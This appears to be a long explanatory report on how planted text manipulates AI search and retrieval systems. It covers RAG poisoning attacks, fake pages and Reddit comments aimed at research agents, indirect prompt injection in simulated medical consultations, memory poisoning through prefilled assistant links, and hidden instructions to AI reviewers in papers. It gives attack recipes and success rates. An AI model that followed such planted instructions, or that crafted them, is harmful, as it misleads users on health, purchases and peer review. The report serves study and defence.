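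There is less evidence on models trained to reason than on models prompted to do so. *CODE* (2026) fed contradictory passages to several trained models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but measured how much longer they reasoned, not whether they ended up with a false answer. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* (2025), in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible false passage came with the question. *Task Matters* also found that models rely more on learned knowledge when the passage is less plausible, as Wu and colleagues had found in older models.

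Several false passages do more damage than one. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 fell steadily as the share of misleading passages grew, and that the models stated their wrong answers more confidently. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that repeating one claim in different words can override models' learned knowledge and can influence them more than varied independent evidence. It also found that models tend to settle on the claims in the earliest passages. A seller could exploit both tendencies by posting several reworded versions of one claim.

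### The PoisonedRAG attack

Zou and colleagues turned these weaknesses into a complete attack, and later researchers have mostly measured their own against it. The attacker picks a question and the false answer that users should receive, then adds a few texts to the document store. Each text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the system selects it for that question. The generation condition is that a model reading it gives the chosen answer. For a single planted text, the chance of success is

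P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(chosen answer | retrieved)

so a text that fails either condition is useless. The conditions can pull against each other, because text written only to match the question may not assert anything. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one that matches the question and one of about 30 words that states the false answer as fact. GPT-4 wrote the second part, usually within two or three attempts.

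The researchers tested 100 questions per dataset and planted five texts for each question. The system retrieved five passages per question. They first assumed the attacker knew nothing about the retrieval software.

| Document store | Genuine passages | Success with PaLM 2 | Success with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93% |
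| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 92% |

Five texts make up about two of every million texts in the smallest store. A large store offers little protection because only the best-matching passages reach the model, and most of the others are about something else. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. Giving the attacker full access to the retrieval software's parameters made little difference.

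When the two parts were tested separately on Natural Questions, text that only matched the question was always retrieved but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false statement alone made up about half of the retrieved passages and produced the false answer 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, the false statement alone succeeded every time, so someone who knew nothing about encoders would have done just as well there by writing a short false page on the subject.

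More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Two designs that assess the retrieved text before relying on it gave the false answer in 70% to 87% of cases. An agent that could search the store several times gave it in 52% to 72%.

### What the success rates measure

The headline figures come from tests that favored the attack. With five texts planted and five passages retrieved, nearly everything the model read was false. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five passages, since the rest were genuine, and when they planted fewer than five texts.

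In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the attack on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. On HotpotQA, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 of 100 responses with five planted passages and in 60 with one.

Even 60 is too high. Like most work in this field, the original study counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong used another language model to judge whether each response endorsed the false answer, the count fell from 60 to 35, with nine more uncertain. On Natural Questions it fell from 64 to 42. Zou and colleagues had checked their results by hand and found only small differences, but their model had been given almost nothing that contradicted the false answer, so it was unlikely to mention that answer only to reject it.

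When Dahal and Xiong also told the model to be wary of unreliable evidence, it endorsed the false answer more often. The rate rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A similar instruction had helped Gemini in Chen and colleagues' tests, but that one specifically asked the model to compare the passage with established facts. The different results may come from the wording or the size of the model.

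Later attacks try to succeed with a single text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced one, CorruptRAG, and reports that it outperformed existing attacks. According to *ToxicRAG* (2026), the basic version presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as current. People use retrieval because facts may have changed since a model's training data ended. The attack exploits this, because the model can't rule out such a change, and a claim that one happened gives it a reason to discount both its learned knowledge and the genuine passages. *ToxicRAG* also includes AuthChain in its comparison, an attack that backs the false answer with made-up evidence and an appeal to authority. That seems at odds with Wan and colleagues' finding that references hardly helped, though they tested ordinary web pages with references added, not texts built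 around them.

Researchers have also defined a successful attack more strictly. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which attacks the same Wikipedia stores, requires the response to contain the false answer and omit the correct one. Dahal and Xiong built a test in which the planted passage yields the false answer only when the model combines it with a genuine passage, so someone who inspected the planted passage alone might not find the false answer.

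### Which real systems are exposed

PoisonedRAG assumes that the attacker knows what users will ask and can add text to the document store. The first assumption is easier to satisfy. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each question after planting their texts, and the attack still succeeded 87% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 79% on MS-MARCO. So the attacker needs to predict a question's subject more than its wording, and a supplement seller can easily guess that shoppers will ask whether a product is safe.

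The kind of question may matter more. All the target questions had short factual answers, such as the name of a company's chief executive. A model asked about safety could hedge by reporting the planted claim alongside a warning, and these success rates don't measure how often that would happen.

Write access varies much more from one system to another. Zou and colleagues suggest that attackers could edit Wikipedia, publish web pages or have an insider add documents to a company's private store. They tested the attack only on offline copies that already contained the planted texts. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that attacks on RAG usually assume write access, which is often unrealistic for private or carefully edited collections.

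A hospital assistant that answers only from a licensed drug reference is hard for outsiders to manipulate, because an attacker would need help from inside the hospital or the publisher. A company's internal assistant is more exposed if its document store includes text from outside, such as customers' emails or support tickets, because anyone who can write to the company can add a document.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia. A system that reads the live encyclopedia would retrieve a false edit only until an editor reverted it, while one that uses a stored snapshot has the weakness that Carlini and colleagues described for training data. Zou and colleagues note that their attack requires editing only a few articles. The planted text would still have to pass as part of an article, though, and a passage that repeats a reader's question would look out of place.

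On the open web, anyone can publish a page, but nobody can be sure that a search engine will return it.

An online marketplace comes closest to meeting both assumptions. Sellers write the product descriptions, so if an assistant answers shoppers' questions from those descriptions, every seller can add text to its document store. If the document store has no medical reference pages, a seller's description doesn't need to outrank them. It may be the only relevant passage when a shopper asks whether a brand of capsules is safe. This is close to the situation in which Jeripity Venkata's models repeated a false sentence almost every time.

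## Planted text on web pages that AI search tools read

Unlike a marketplace seller, someone who publishes on the open web depends on a search engine to show their text to an assistant. The assistant sends a query and gets back a ranked list of links, each with a snippet of about 25 words. It may then fetch some of the pages in full.

Planting text on web pages gives an attacker less control than in the PoisonedRAG tests, because search engines consider a site's standing as well as its relevance, and try to remove spam. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech (not the team behind the pretraining experiments) cite an estimate that businesses spend more than $80 billion a year on getting pages to rank well in ordinary search. A deep-research agent is an AI system that runs many web searches and writes a report with citations. It splits the user's question into smaller ones and words them differently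 on each run, so the attacker can't predict the queries.

An attacker can get around these obstacles by choosing a question that no other page answers, or by adding text to a page that search engines already return.

### A question no other page answered

In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain invented such a question. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says a search specialist had told him that people were changing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He wrote one called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", about a South Dakota contest that never took place, and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating his ranking as fact, although his site gets little traffic.

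He did the same with an article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched for the subject, and Google's summary described two of the made-up officers and listed their cities.

An invented topic is the easiest case for an attacker. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that hardly anyone had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so the subject was easy to dominate. Germain had in effect created his own data void, since his page was the only one that matched the query. The search tool was therefore almost certain to return it, and neither other pages nor anything the models had learned in training contradicted it.

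Planting a false claim was harder once a competing one was online. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article about a later contest in Paris that she had supposedly won, but the AI tool she tried to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because the BBC's report and several blog posts had by then repeated his ranking, even though the BBC was explaining that it was false. If he is right, debunking a planted claim can help it rank. But he was guessing from one failed attempt, and nobody measured how often either article fooled an AI tool.

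The seller of a new brand of ashwagandha capsules starts with the same advantage as Germain, because nobody else has written about the brand.

### Pages that recur across many questions

Zhang and colleagues studied the other approach, adding text to a page that search engines already return. They focused on pages the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. An attacker who adds text to one of these pages benefits from its existing place in the search results.

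The method depends on the same pages coming up repeatedly. To measure this, the team wrote 230 questions on 199 topics, had a model reword each one ten ways, and randomly picked 11 groups containing 176 questions. The topics included cancelling Xfinity internet service, Mexican restaurants near Austin, cryptocurrencies, dating apps for divorced men over 50, and supplements for weight loss. The researchers chose the original topics because people value community advice on them and manipulation could be profitable, so the results don't describe web searches in general.

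They ran the questions through three open-source research systems, all of which used Google results. For a page u and a group of questions Q, they defined recurrence as

ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

where R(q) is the set of pages that the system retrieved for question q, and 1[…] equals 1 if u is among them and 0 if not. A page that comes up for 6 of 11 questions has a recurrence of 0.55. The measure takes no account of how high the page ranked or whether the report used it.

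| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Share that was user-generated | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for two or more questions in a group | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Most questions in one group that led to the same page | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the user-generated pages. Wikipedia was one of five platforms that together made up less than 9%. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reports that Google says it gives Reddit no special preference in search. Reddit wouldn't need special preference to appear in results, because a long thread about cancelling Xfinity matches almost any wording of the question.

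OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing a Roomba with a Dyson vacuum cleaner. Even so, a video is a less convenient target than it might seem, because the systems read only its title, description and any available comments, and a stranger can change only the comments.

The number of user-generated pages that the systems retrieved more than once varied widely by topic. STORM retrieved 48 such pages for the questions about Xfinity. For weight-loss supplements it retrieved one, and the other two systems retrieved none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that other sources, such as health authorities, dominate the results for supplements.

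Zhang and colleagues could see which pages commercial agents cite, but not which ones they retrieve. Gemini Deep Research cited user-generated pages in 623 of 5,157 citations, or 12.1%, including one video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited for 19 questions. OpenAI Deep Research cited such pages in 3 of 748, or 0.4%. That low figure doesn't prove OpenAI's agent is safe, because the agent may rarely retrieve such pages, or it may read them and cite something else. Zhang and colleagues also mention earlier work by Mochizuki and others, who judged that outsiders could easily alter 7% to 30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

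### Thirteen words in a search result

The researchers simulated the attack to avoid misleading anyone. Their software sat between each of the three open systems and the search service. Whenever the search returned a target page, the software added a promotional sentence to the text before it reached the agent. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote both the planted text and the agents' reports.

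The sentences averaged about 13 words, and each promoted something that doesn't exist. One recommended a restaurant called Sol Azteca, and another said that many customers cancel Xfinity through a service called CancelEase. Because the names were fictional, a report could only have got them from the planted text, and none appeared in runs where the agent hadn't received it. The chance of a mention is therefore

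Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

where exposure means that the search returned the altered text to the agent. With one page altered, Co-STORM received the text in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 50.6% of those, so the overall rate was 0.606 × 0.506 = 30.7%.

| System | Where the text was | Exposure | Mention, if exposed | Mention, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | One page | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
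| | Three pages | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| | A whole subreddit or similar | 66.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| STORM | One page | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| | Three pages | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| | A whole subreddit or similar | 90.3% | 56.9% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | One page | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| | Three pages | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |
| | A whole subreddit or similar | 86.4% | 23.1% | 20.0% |

Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the fictional product and 34–61% cited the altered page. The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the text planted on one page, but the detailed results show that this is the share of exposed runs whose reports named the product.

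The systems handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its notes, so it cited the altered page whenever it received that page. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each part of its report, which removed much of the planted text. Altering a whole subreddit made OmniThink more likely to receive the planted text but less likely to use it.

Some subjects looked easier to attack than others. With one altered page, STORM named a made-up roadside assistance company in every exposed run but never named a made-up cryptocurrency called BananaCoin. The researchers suspect that models treat an unknown currency as less credible than an unknown towing firm. But each group had only 11 to 33 questions, and the results were noisy. For example, Co-STORM named CancelEase in 41% of exposed runs in the main experiment and 72% in a separate test of text length, although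 both used about 13 words on the same subject.

When the planted text in that test was about eight words long, the three systems cited the altered page in most exposed runs but named the service in only 15% to 43% of them. A sentence of about 20 words was enough to raise that rate to 100% on Co-STORM and 89% on STORM, and longer passages did no better.

### How realistic the simulation was

The snippet results cover only cases where the search engine shows the planted sentence. Someone who comments on a long thread can't control which 25 or so words appear in the snippet, so a real attack would succeed less often than in the table.

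A second experiment avoided this assumption by giving the agents whole archived Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic, the worst position for an attacker because some systems cut off long text. The planted text made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents read. Among exposed runs, Co-STORM still named the product 52.5% of the time, STORM 40.6% and OmniThink 29.7%. Across all runs, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%, respectively.

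Other simplifications favoured the attack. No moderator could delete the text, and the agents saw it immediately, whereas a search engine takes time to index a new comment. The researchers also chose their target pages from logs of the agents' searches. Someone attacking a commercial service wouldn't have those logs but could run an open system and use its logs instead. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, about a fifth of those either one found, so a list of target pages from one system would only partly carry over to another.

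A larger commercial model might treat an unfamiliar name more cautiously than GPT-4o-mini did, but Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that a better model may not protect much when other sources don't cover the subject.

In most of these tests, the other sources didn't address the planted claim. The agent could add Sol Azteca to a list of good restaurants in Austin, for example, without contradicting anything it had read. But pages that warn of liver injury would contradict a comment claiming that daily ashwagandha carries no risk. The Cornell Tech experiments don't measure how often an agent would repeat a planted claim that other pages contradict.

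### A fake compound in answers about supplements

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through their forums. Several communities changed their moderation in response, and 404 Media reported on the attempts in June 2026. The moderators' accounts are evidence that people try the method, but not that it works.

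Zhang and colleagues then estimated what such an attack could do. They took posts from communities such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides in which people were deciding whether to take something, and turned them into 460 questions about compounds with little reliable evidence behind them. The planted text promoted a compound that didn't exist. Written as a user's comment, it said that the compound in question had been disappointing and that switching to the invented one had brought better energy and recovery.

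Co-STORM received the text for 99 of the 460 questions (21.5%), cited it for 97 and named the fake compound in 46 reports (10%). The paper describes these 46 reports as recommending the compound, but it only measured whether the name appeared. In the paper's example, the report mentions that some users had switched to the fake compound for better results. A reader might act on that, but it is weaker than a recommendation. The report also presented one person's comment as the experience of "some" users.

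The questions came from Reddit, which probably made the search more likely to return Reddit threads. In the main experiment, questions about the best supplements for building muscle or losing weight produced no exposures on Co-STORM or STORM. Ashwagandha, which medical sites cover, is probably closer to those subjects than to an experimental peptide that people discuss mostly on forums.

### Which comments reach the answer

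Someone who posts on Reddit also has to get the comment noticed among hundreds of others. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined which comments Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search tool, quotes. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts in 20 communities, on subjects such as finance, health, law and relationships, and submitted each one three times. They then collected the 14.68 million comments in the threads behind the 30,000 answers and compared those the tool used with those it did not.

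The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and replied directly to the original post. It also favoured formal language and direct instructions over accounts of personal experience. When it did use someone's experience, it tended to drop the first-person wording, so "this worked for me" could become a general statement.

These preferences would suit an attacker, because promotional text is often formal and directive, and an attacker can buy or automate the votes that make a comment prominent. Removing the first person also hides that a claim is one stranger's story, which a reader would recognize from "I switched and felt better." However, Goyal and colleagues weren't studying manipulation, and other search tools may select differently.

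Goyal and colleagues also found that repeating a question often changed the answer, mostly because the tool retrieved different posts. A planted comment that reaches one user may therefore not reach the next person who asks the same question. This variation also makes the effect harder to audit, since one answer free of the planted claim is only weak evidence that other users won't see it.

### Blocking, screening and comparing reports

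The simplest defence is to ignore user-generated content. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms in Co-STORM. This stopped their attack completely but reduced the agent's sources from an average of 12.5 per question to 10.2, and the agent didn't run extra searches to replace the lost ones.

The researchers conclude that blocking lowers the quality of reports, but they measured only a small drop. The average score from an automatic grader fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the variety of sources fell from 0.604 to 0.585 on a scale based on text similarity. They argue that these measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and miss the value of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since the answer to a question about cancelling a contract may depend on what other customers went through, but the experiment doesn't show it. Blocking also doesn't affect a seller's own website,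 where Germain-style pages appear.

A more selective approach is to screen each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. The team calculated that if a language model did the screening, checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. They didn't test how well such a model would spot planted text.

The researchers tested filters based on perplexity, which can catch attacks that use strings of odd, unpredictable tokens. They ran three detectors on 300 snippets containing planted text and 300 genuine ones of similar length. Given a random snippet of each kind, the detectors could tell them apart between 61.5% and 67.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The planted snippets were the more predictable ones, because a language model had written them and people on forums write less smoothly. A filter that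 removes unusual text would therefore tend to throw out genuine comments and keep the advertising.

To check whether manipulated reports look different from clean ones, the team compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions from the same group. For Co-STORM, the average on one similarity scale was 0.857 for the manipulated and clean pairs, and 0.723 for the clean reports on different questions. They conclude that filtering reports by their similarity to clean ones can't detect the attack.

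The comparison favored the attacker, since two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But the conclusion is probably right, because one extra sentence about a restaurant barely changes a report of around 500 words. An operator also wouldn't normally have a clean report to compare against.

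### What marketers claim and what researchers have measured

Germain and the Cornell Tech team were testing weaknesses, but businesses use similar techniques to sell things. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing web content so that AI search tools will retrieve, cite or repeat it. Much GEO is ordinary marketing, such as a shop describing its products clearly. It becomes context manipulation when the text is deliberately false or when a company poses as a satisfied customer.

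Aggarwal and colleagues formally defined GEO and tested the effect of wording in controlled experiments. According to Zhang and colleagues, they showed that authoritative language, quotations, statistics and citations can affect whether a source appears in an AI answer. Wan and colleagues found that added references didn't help a paragraph win a dispute, but the two findings are compatible because a source can appear in an answer without the model accepting its side. The Aggarwal and Wan studies both started with pages that a search had already returned, so neither shows that better wording gets a page retrieved.

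Marketers make larger claims on weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite case studies in which agencies credit Reddit campaigns with more sign-ups or better visibility in AI answers. They call the reports of higher profits anecdotal. Agencies have no incentive to publish their failures, and sales can rise during a campaign for other reasons.

Profound, an AI marketing company, analysed more than 4 billion citations and found that Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. That makes Reddit an attractive target for planted text, but the count includes honest comments as well as planted ones. The finding also doesn't apply to every product, as OpenAI's research agent cited almost no user-generated pages in the Cornell Tech tests.

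Germain mentions a study, which he doesn't name in the interview, that found that in about 44% of cases where someone asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. This suggests that self-serving rankings often reach the model, but it doesn't show how often they change its recommendation, since some of those companies might have come first anyway.

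He also found examples with higher stakes. Answers about one medical product drew on a fake study that its maker had put online, and some financial answers relied on sponsored articles. These are individual cases, with no estimate of how common they are. In a well-known episode, by contrast, Google's AI made an ordinary retrieval error when it told users to put glue in pizza sauce. The advice came from an 11-year-old Reddit joke that was not written to fool an AI system.

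People also plant falsehoods without anything to sell. Zhang and colleagues cite one editor who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia. The hoax went undetected for more than a decade, until 2022. The editor was writing for human readers and started long before AI search existed, but the case shows that planted text can survive moderation when few people know the subject well enough to object.

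In May 2026, Google (2026) published a guide to its AI search features that says ordinary search optimization still applies and tries to correct common myths about GEO. The next month it added that llms.txt files, which some site owners publish for AI systems to read, neither help nor harm a site in Google Search. Google has an interest in discouraging people from gaming its results, but unlike most GEO agencies, it knows how its search works.

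### Google's spam policy

Google also changed its spam policy on 15 May 2026, the day it announced the guide. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results, automatically or after human review.

eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* links the change to the BBC investigation. Google presents it as a clarification of rules that it already enforced, and the entry in Google's *Latest documentation updates* gives the reason as making clear that the policy covers all of Google Search. PPC Land (2026) likewise reports that the update added no new rules. The revised wording therefore doesn't by itself show that Google's AI answers became harder to manipulate. Google released a general spam update in August 2026, but that isn't a test of its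 AI answers either.

The policy covers hidden text, pages stuffed with keywords, and large numbers of pages generated mainly to affect rankings. A company that fills its own website with such pages risks losing its place in the results. Germain's article was a single readable page with none of these features, so Google would have had to check whether the contest had taken place to recognise the article as an attempt at manipulation.

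Another Google rule covers pages that an outside company publishes on a well-ranked site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as sponsored reviews of payday loans on an educational site. Google can penalise these pages manually, but it no longer does so for results shown in the European Economic Area, where it may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site.

That rule explicitly excludes forums and comment sections. A planted Reddit comment can still count as spam under the general definition, but the penalties apply to sites and pages, not to comments. Google could demote the whole thread in its results, but that would also bury the genuine advice in it. Deleting the comment is up to Reddit and its volunteer moderators. Google's policy doesn't apply to other companies' assistants, which may keep repeating a page after Google has demoted it.

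## Hidden instructions and false memories

A model treats a planted Reddit comment as evidence, which it weighs against other pages and may reject. In indirect prompt injection, the planted text is an instruction that changes how the model handles everything else it reads. Suppose a page contains an instruction for AI assistants to leave out safety warnings about ashwagandha. If the model follows it, the shopper gets no warning, even if every other page in the search results describes liver injury. The page may contain no false statements, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it.

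### Why a model may follow a document

A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text, whereas an ordinary program keeps its commands separate from the files it processes. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority, but whether a model treats a sentence as a command still depends on patterns it learned in training.

A model can't defend against hidden instructions by ignoring every instruction in a document. Someone who uploads a form may want the model to follow the directions on it, and a recipe consists mostly of commands. The model has to infer which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write one that looks like one of these.

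The person and the model may also see different versions of the same document. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge quoted by the news site Techdirt, warned in 2025 that a tool summarising a legal brief reads all the text in the file, including white text on a white background. He suspected that such a tool might not distinguish a court's standing orders from instructions that a party had hidden in a filing. In August 2026, Techdirt reported that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden such instructions in court filings, and hid more after the court noticed. Lawyers who tried the trick on several models found that some quickly detected it and others didn't.

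Summaries are an obvious target for hidden instructions because people often ask for them instead of reading the document. The paper *ChatGPT* (2025) describes earlier research in which a single instruction inside an uploaded file could override the user's request for a summary or an answer.

### Dangerous advice in simulated consultations

The best-known medical test appears in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025). The team wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a problem, asks for treatment, receives a recommendation and then asks whether it is safe. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, both with and without injected text, producing 216 dialogues.

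An injection counted as successful if the model's main recommendation was unsafe or unsuitable for that patient. The model made such a recommendation in 102 of the 108 dialogues with an injection (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without one.

| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Unsafe advice after the safety question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
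| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

The models recommended the opioid oxycodone for tension headaches and coughs, and another opioid, meperidine, to a patient whose antidepressant makes it dangerous. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini also recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. Claude refused all three times. The case closest to what a supplement seller might attempt was red ginseng, which the models recommended in all 45 dialogues, including ones about cancer and rectal bleeding. In 41 of them, the models still recommended it after the patient asked about safety.

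After the safety question, the models still gave unsafe opioid advice in 18 of 36 dialogues with an injection. The attack probably didn't cause all of these responses, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of 36 dialogues without an injection.

The abstract reports success in 91.7% of "extremely high-harm" scenarios, or 33 of 36. But the paper lists five such scenarios, which makes 45 dialogues, and the refusals it describes imply 42 successes, or 93.3%. The figures for the two highest harm levels seem to be swapped. The discrepancy doesn't affect the overall result.

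The team then tried a refined version of the thalidomide attack on larger models, with five runs each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. None of them recommended it without the injection. Five runs of one scenario are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the weakness wasn't confined to small or old models.

A program added the text to the patient's own message before the message reached the model, so nothing indicated that anyone else had written it. Lee and colleagues meant this to represent a malicious browser extension or a compromised plug-in. An attacker would need to get such software onto the patient's device or into the service, which is much harder than publishing a web page. Text on a web page would instead reach the model as a search result, and a model may be less likely to act on it. The 94.4% therefore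 doesn't estimate how often a planted page would produce the same advice.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of instructions, because the text injected for the most dangerous drugs included made-up meta-analyses or clinical guidelines. The team judged that without fabricated evidence, text tailored to the patient often failed for these drugs. Instructions alone may be enough to make a model recommend ginseng but not to overcome its safety training against recommending thalidomide.

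### Notes that outlast the conversation

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. But the notes an assistant saves about its user, such as a preferred writing style, project details, or a standing request to cite sources, carry over to later conversations, so a false note can influence answers long after the user has forgotten the page it came from.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to plant such notes to promote themselves, and named the practice "AI recommendation poisoning". The companies use a link, often behind a "Summarize with AI" button on their blog, that opens the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains the request for a summary that the reader expects, but also a request to remember the company as a trusted source. As in the medical study, the added request looks as if the user wrote it.

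If the assistant saves the note, it may favour the company when the user later asks about something else. Someone who clicked a summary button on a supplement seller's article about sleep could ask about liver safety weeks later and get an answer that cites the seller's website. The website wouldn't need to rank above a medical site in search results, because the note gives the assistant a reason to prefer the seller. Deleting the article wouldn't remove the note. The note also contains only a claim that a source is trustworthy, which is harder to check than a claim about a drug.

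Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminal groups. They came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Some prompts instructed the assistant not only to trust the company but also to save whole passages of its marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to get a website cited more often.

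These are counts of attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the notes, or whether any answer changed. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, are hypothetical. It also says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Fifty prompts aren't enough to support its suggestion that the technique is "already widespread", especially when we don't know how many links it examined. Microsoft also sells software that searches for such links.

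Microsoft lists two ways to plant a note besides prefilled links: instructions inside a document or web page that the assistant processes, and prompts that a user copies and pastes in. Its researchers observed only the links. A user who hovers over the button can see the full message in the link's address, and most assistants let users view and delete saved notes, but users who don't suspect anything have little reason to check.

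### Messages to AI reviewers

The best-documented cases of people hiding instructions to change a judgement come from academic peer review. Experts review a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and some now have a chatbot do the review, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide instructions to the chatbot in the paper.

According to the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, Nikkei Asia found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 2025 in preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) from 14 institutions in eight countries, mostly in computer science. The journal Nature found them in at least 18 studies. Researchers typically used white or tiny text to ask for a positive review. One paper had 186 words of "review requirements" in the space after a full stop, telling the model to emphasise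 the paper's strengths and treat any weakness as minor and easy to fix. The practice apparently spread after an Nvidia researcher suggested it on social media in November 2024 as protection against harsh AI reviews.

A hidden instruction has since turned up in a published paper, which the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* in November 2026. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* reports that the instruction was in the data availability statement, and that the authors admitted adding it when they revised the manuscript. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another case, in which the research-integrity investigator Nick Brown found an instruction inside a graph in a preprint. The text was tiny and exactly matched the graph's colour, and it was missing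 from the version the journal published.

Brown found it by searching for typical wording, which misses instructions phrased differently, so the number of known cases is a minimum. None of these cases shows that a hidden message got a paper accepted, because nobody has established whether a reviewer gave the file to a chatbot.

### How often recent models follow hidden instructions

In 2026, organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested this on real reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They hid an instruction in every submitted PDF that told a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each paper's phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

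The phrases appeared in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers checked each one by hand and rejected 497 papers that belonged to 398 of these reviewers. In each case, a reviewer had given the file to a model, the model had followed the hidden instruction, and the reviewer had left the phrases in. The instruction's success rate can't be calculated from these reviews, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model without the phrases appearing in their reviews. When the organisers tested the instruction shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time.

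Adding a harmless phrase doesn't change the verdict, though. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested instructions to give a positive review. (This isn't the team that counted state media articles in training data.) They had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to two other machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, once as written and once with a hidden instruction. The table gives the range of results across the three conference years for papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10.

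| Model | Score rose | Score rose to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (2026) | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 36–78% | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 7–13% | 0.3–5% |

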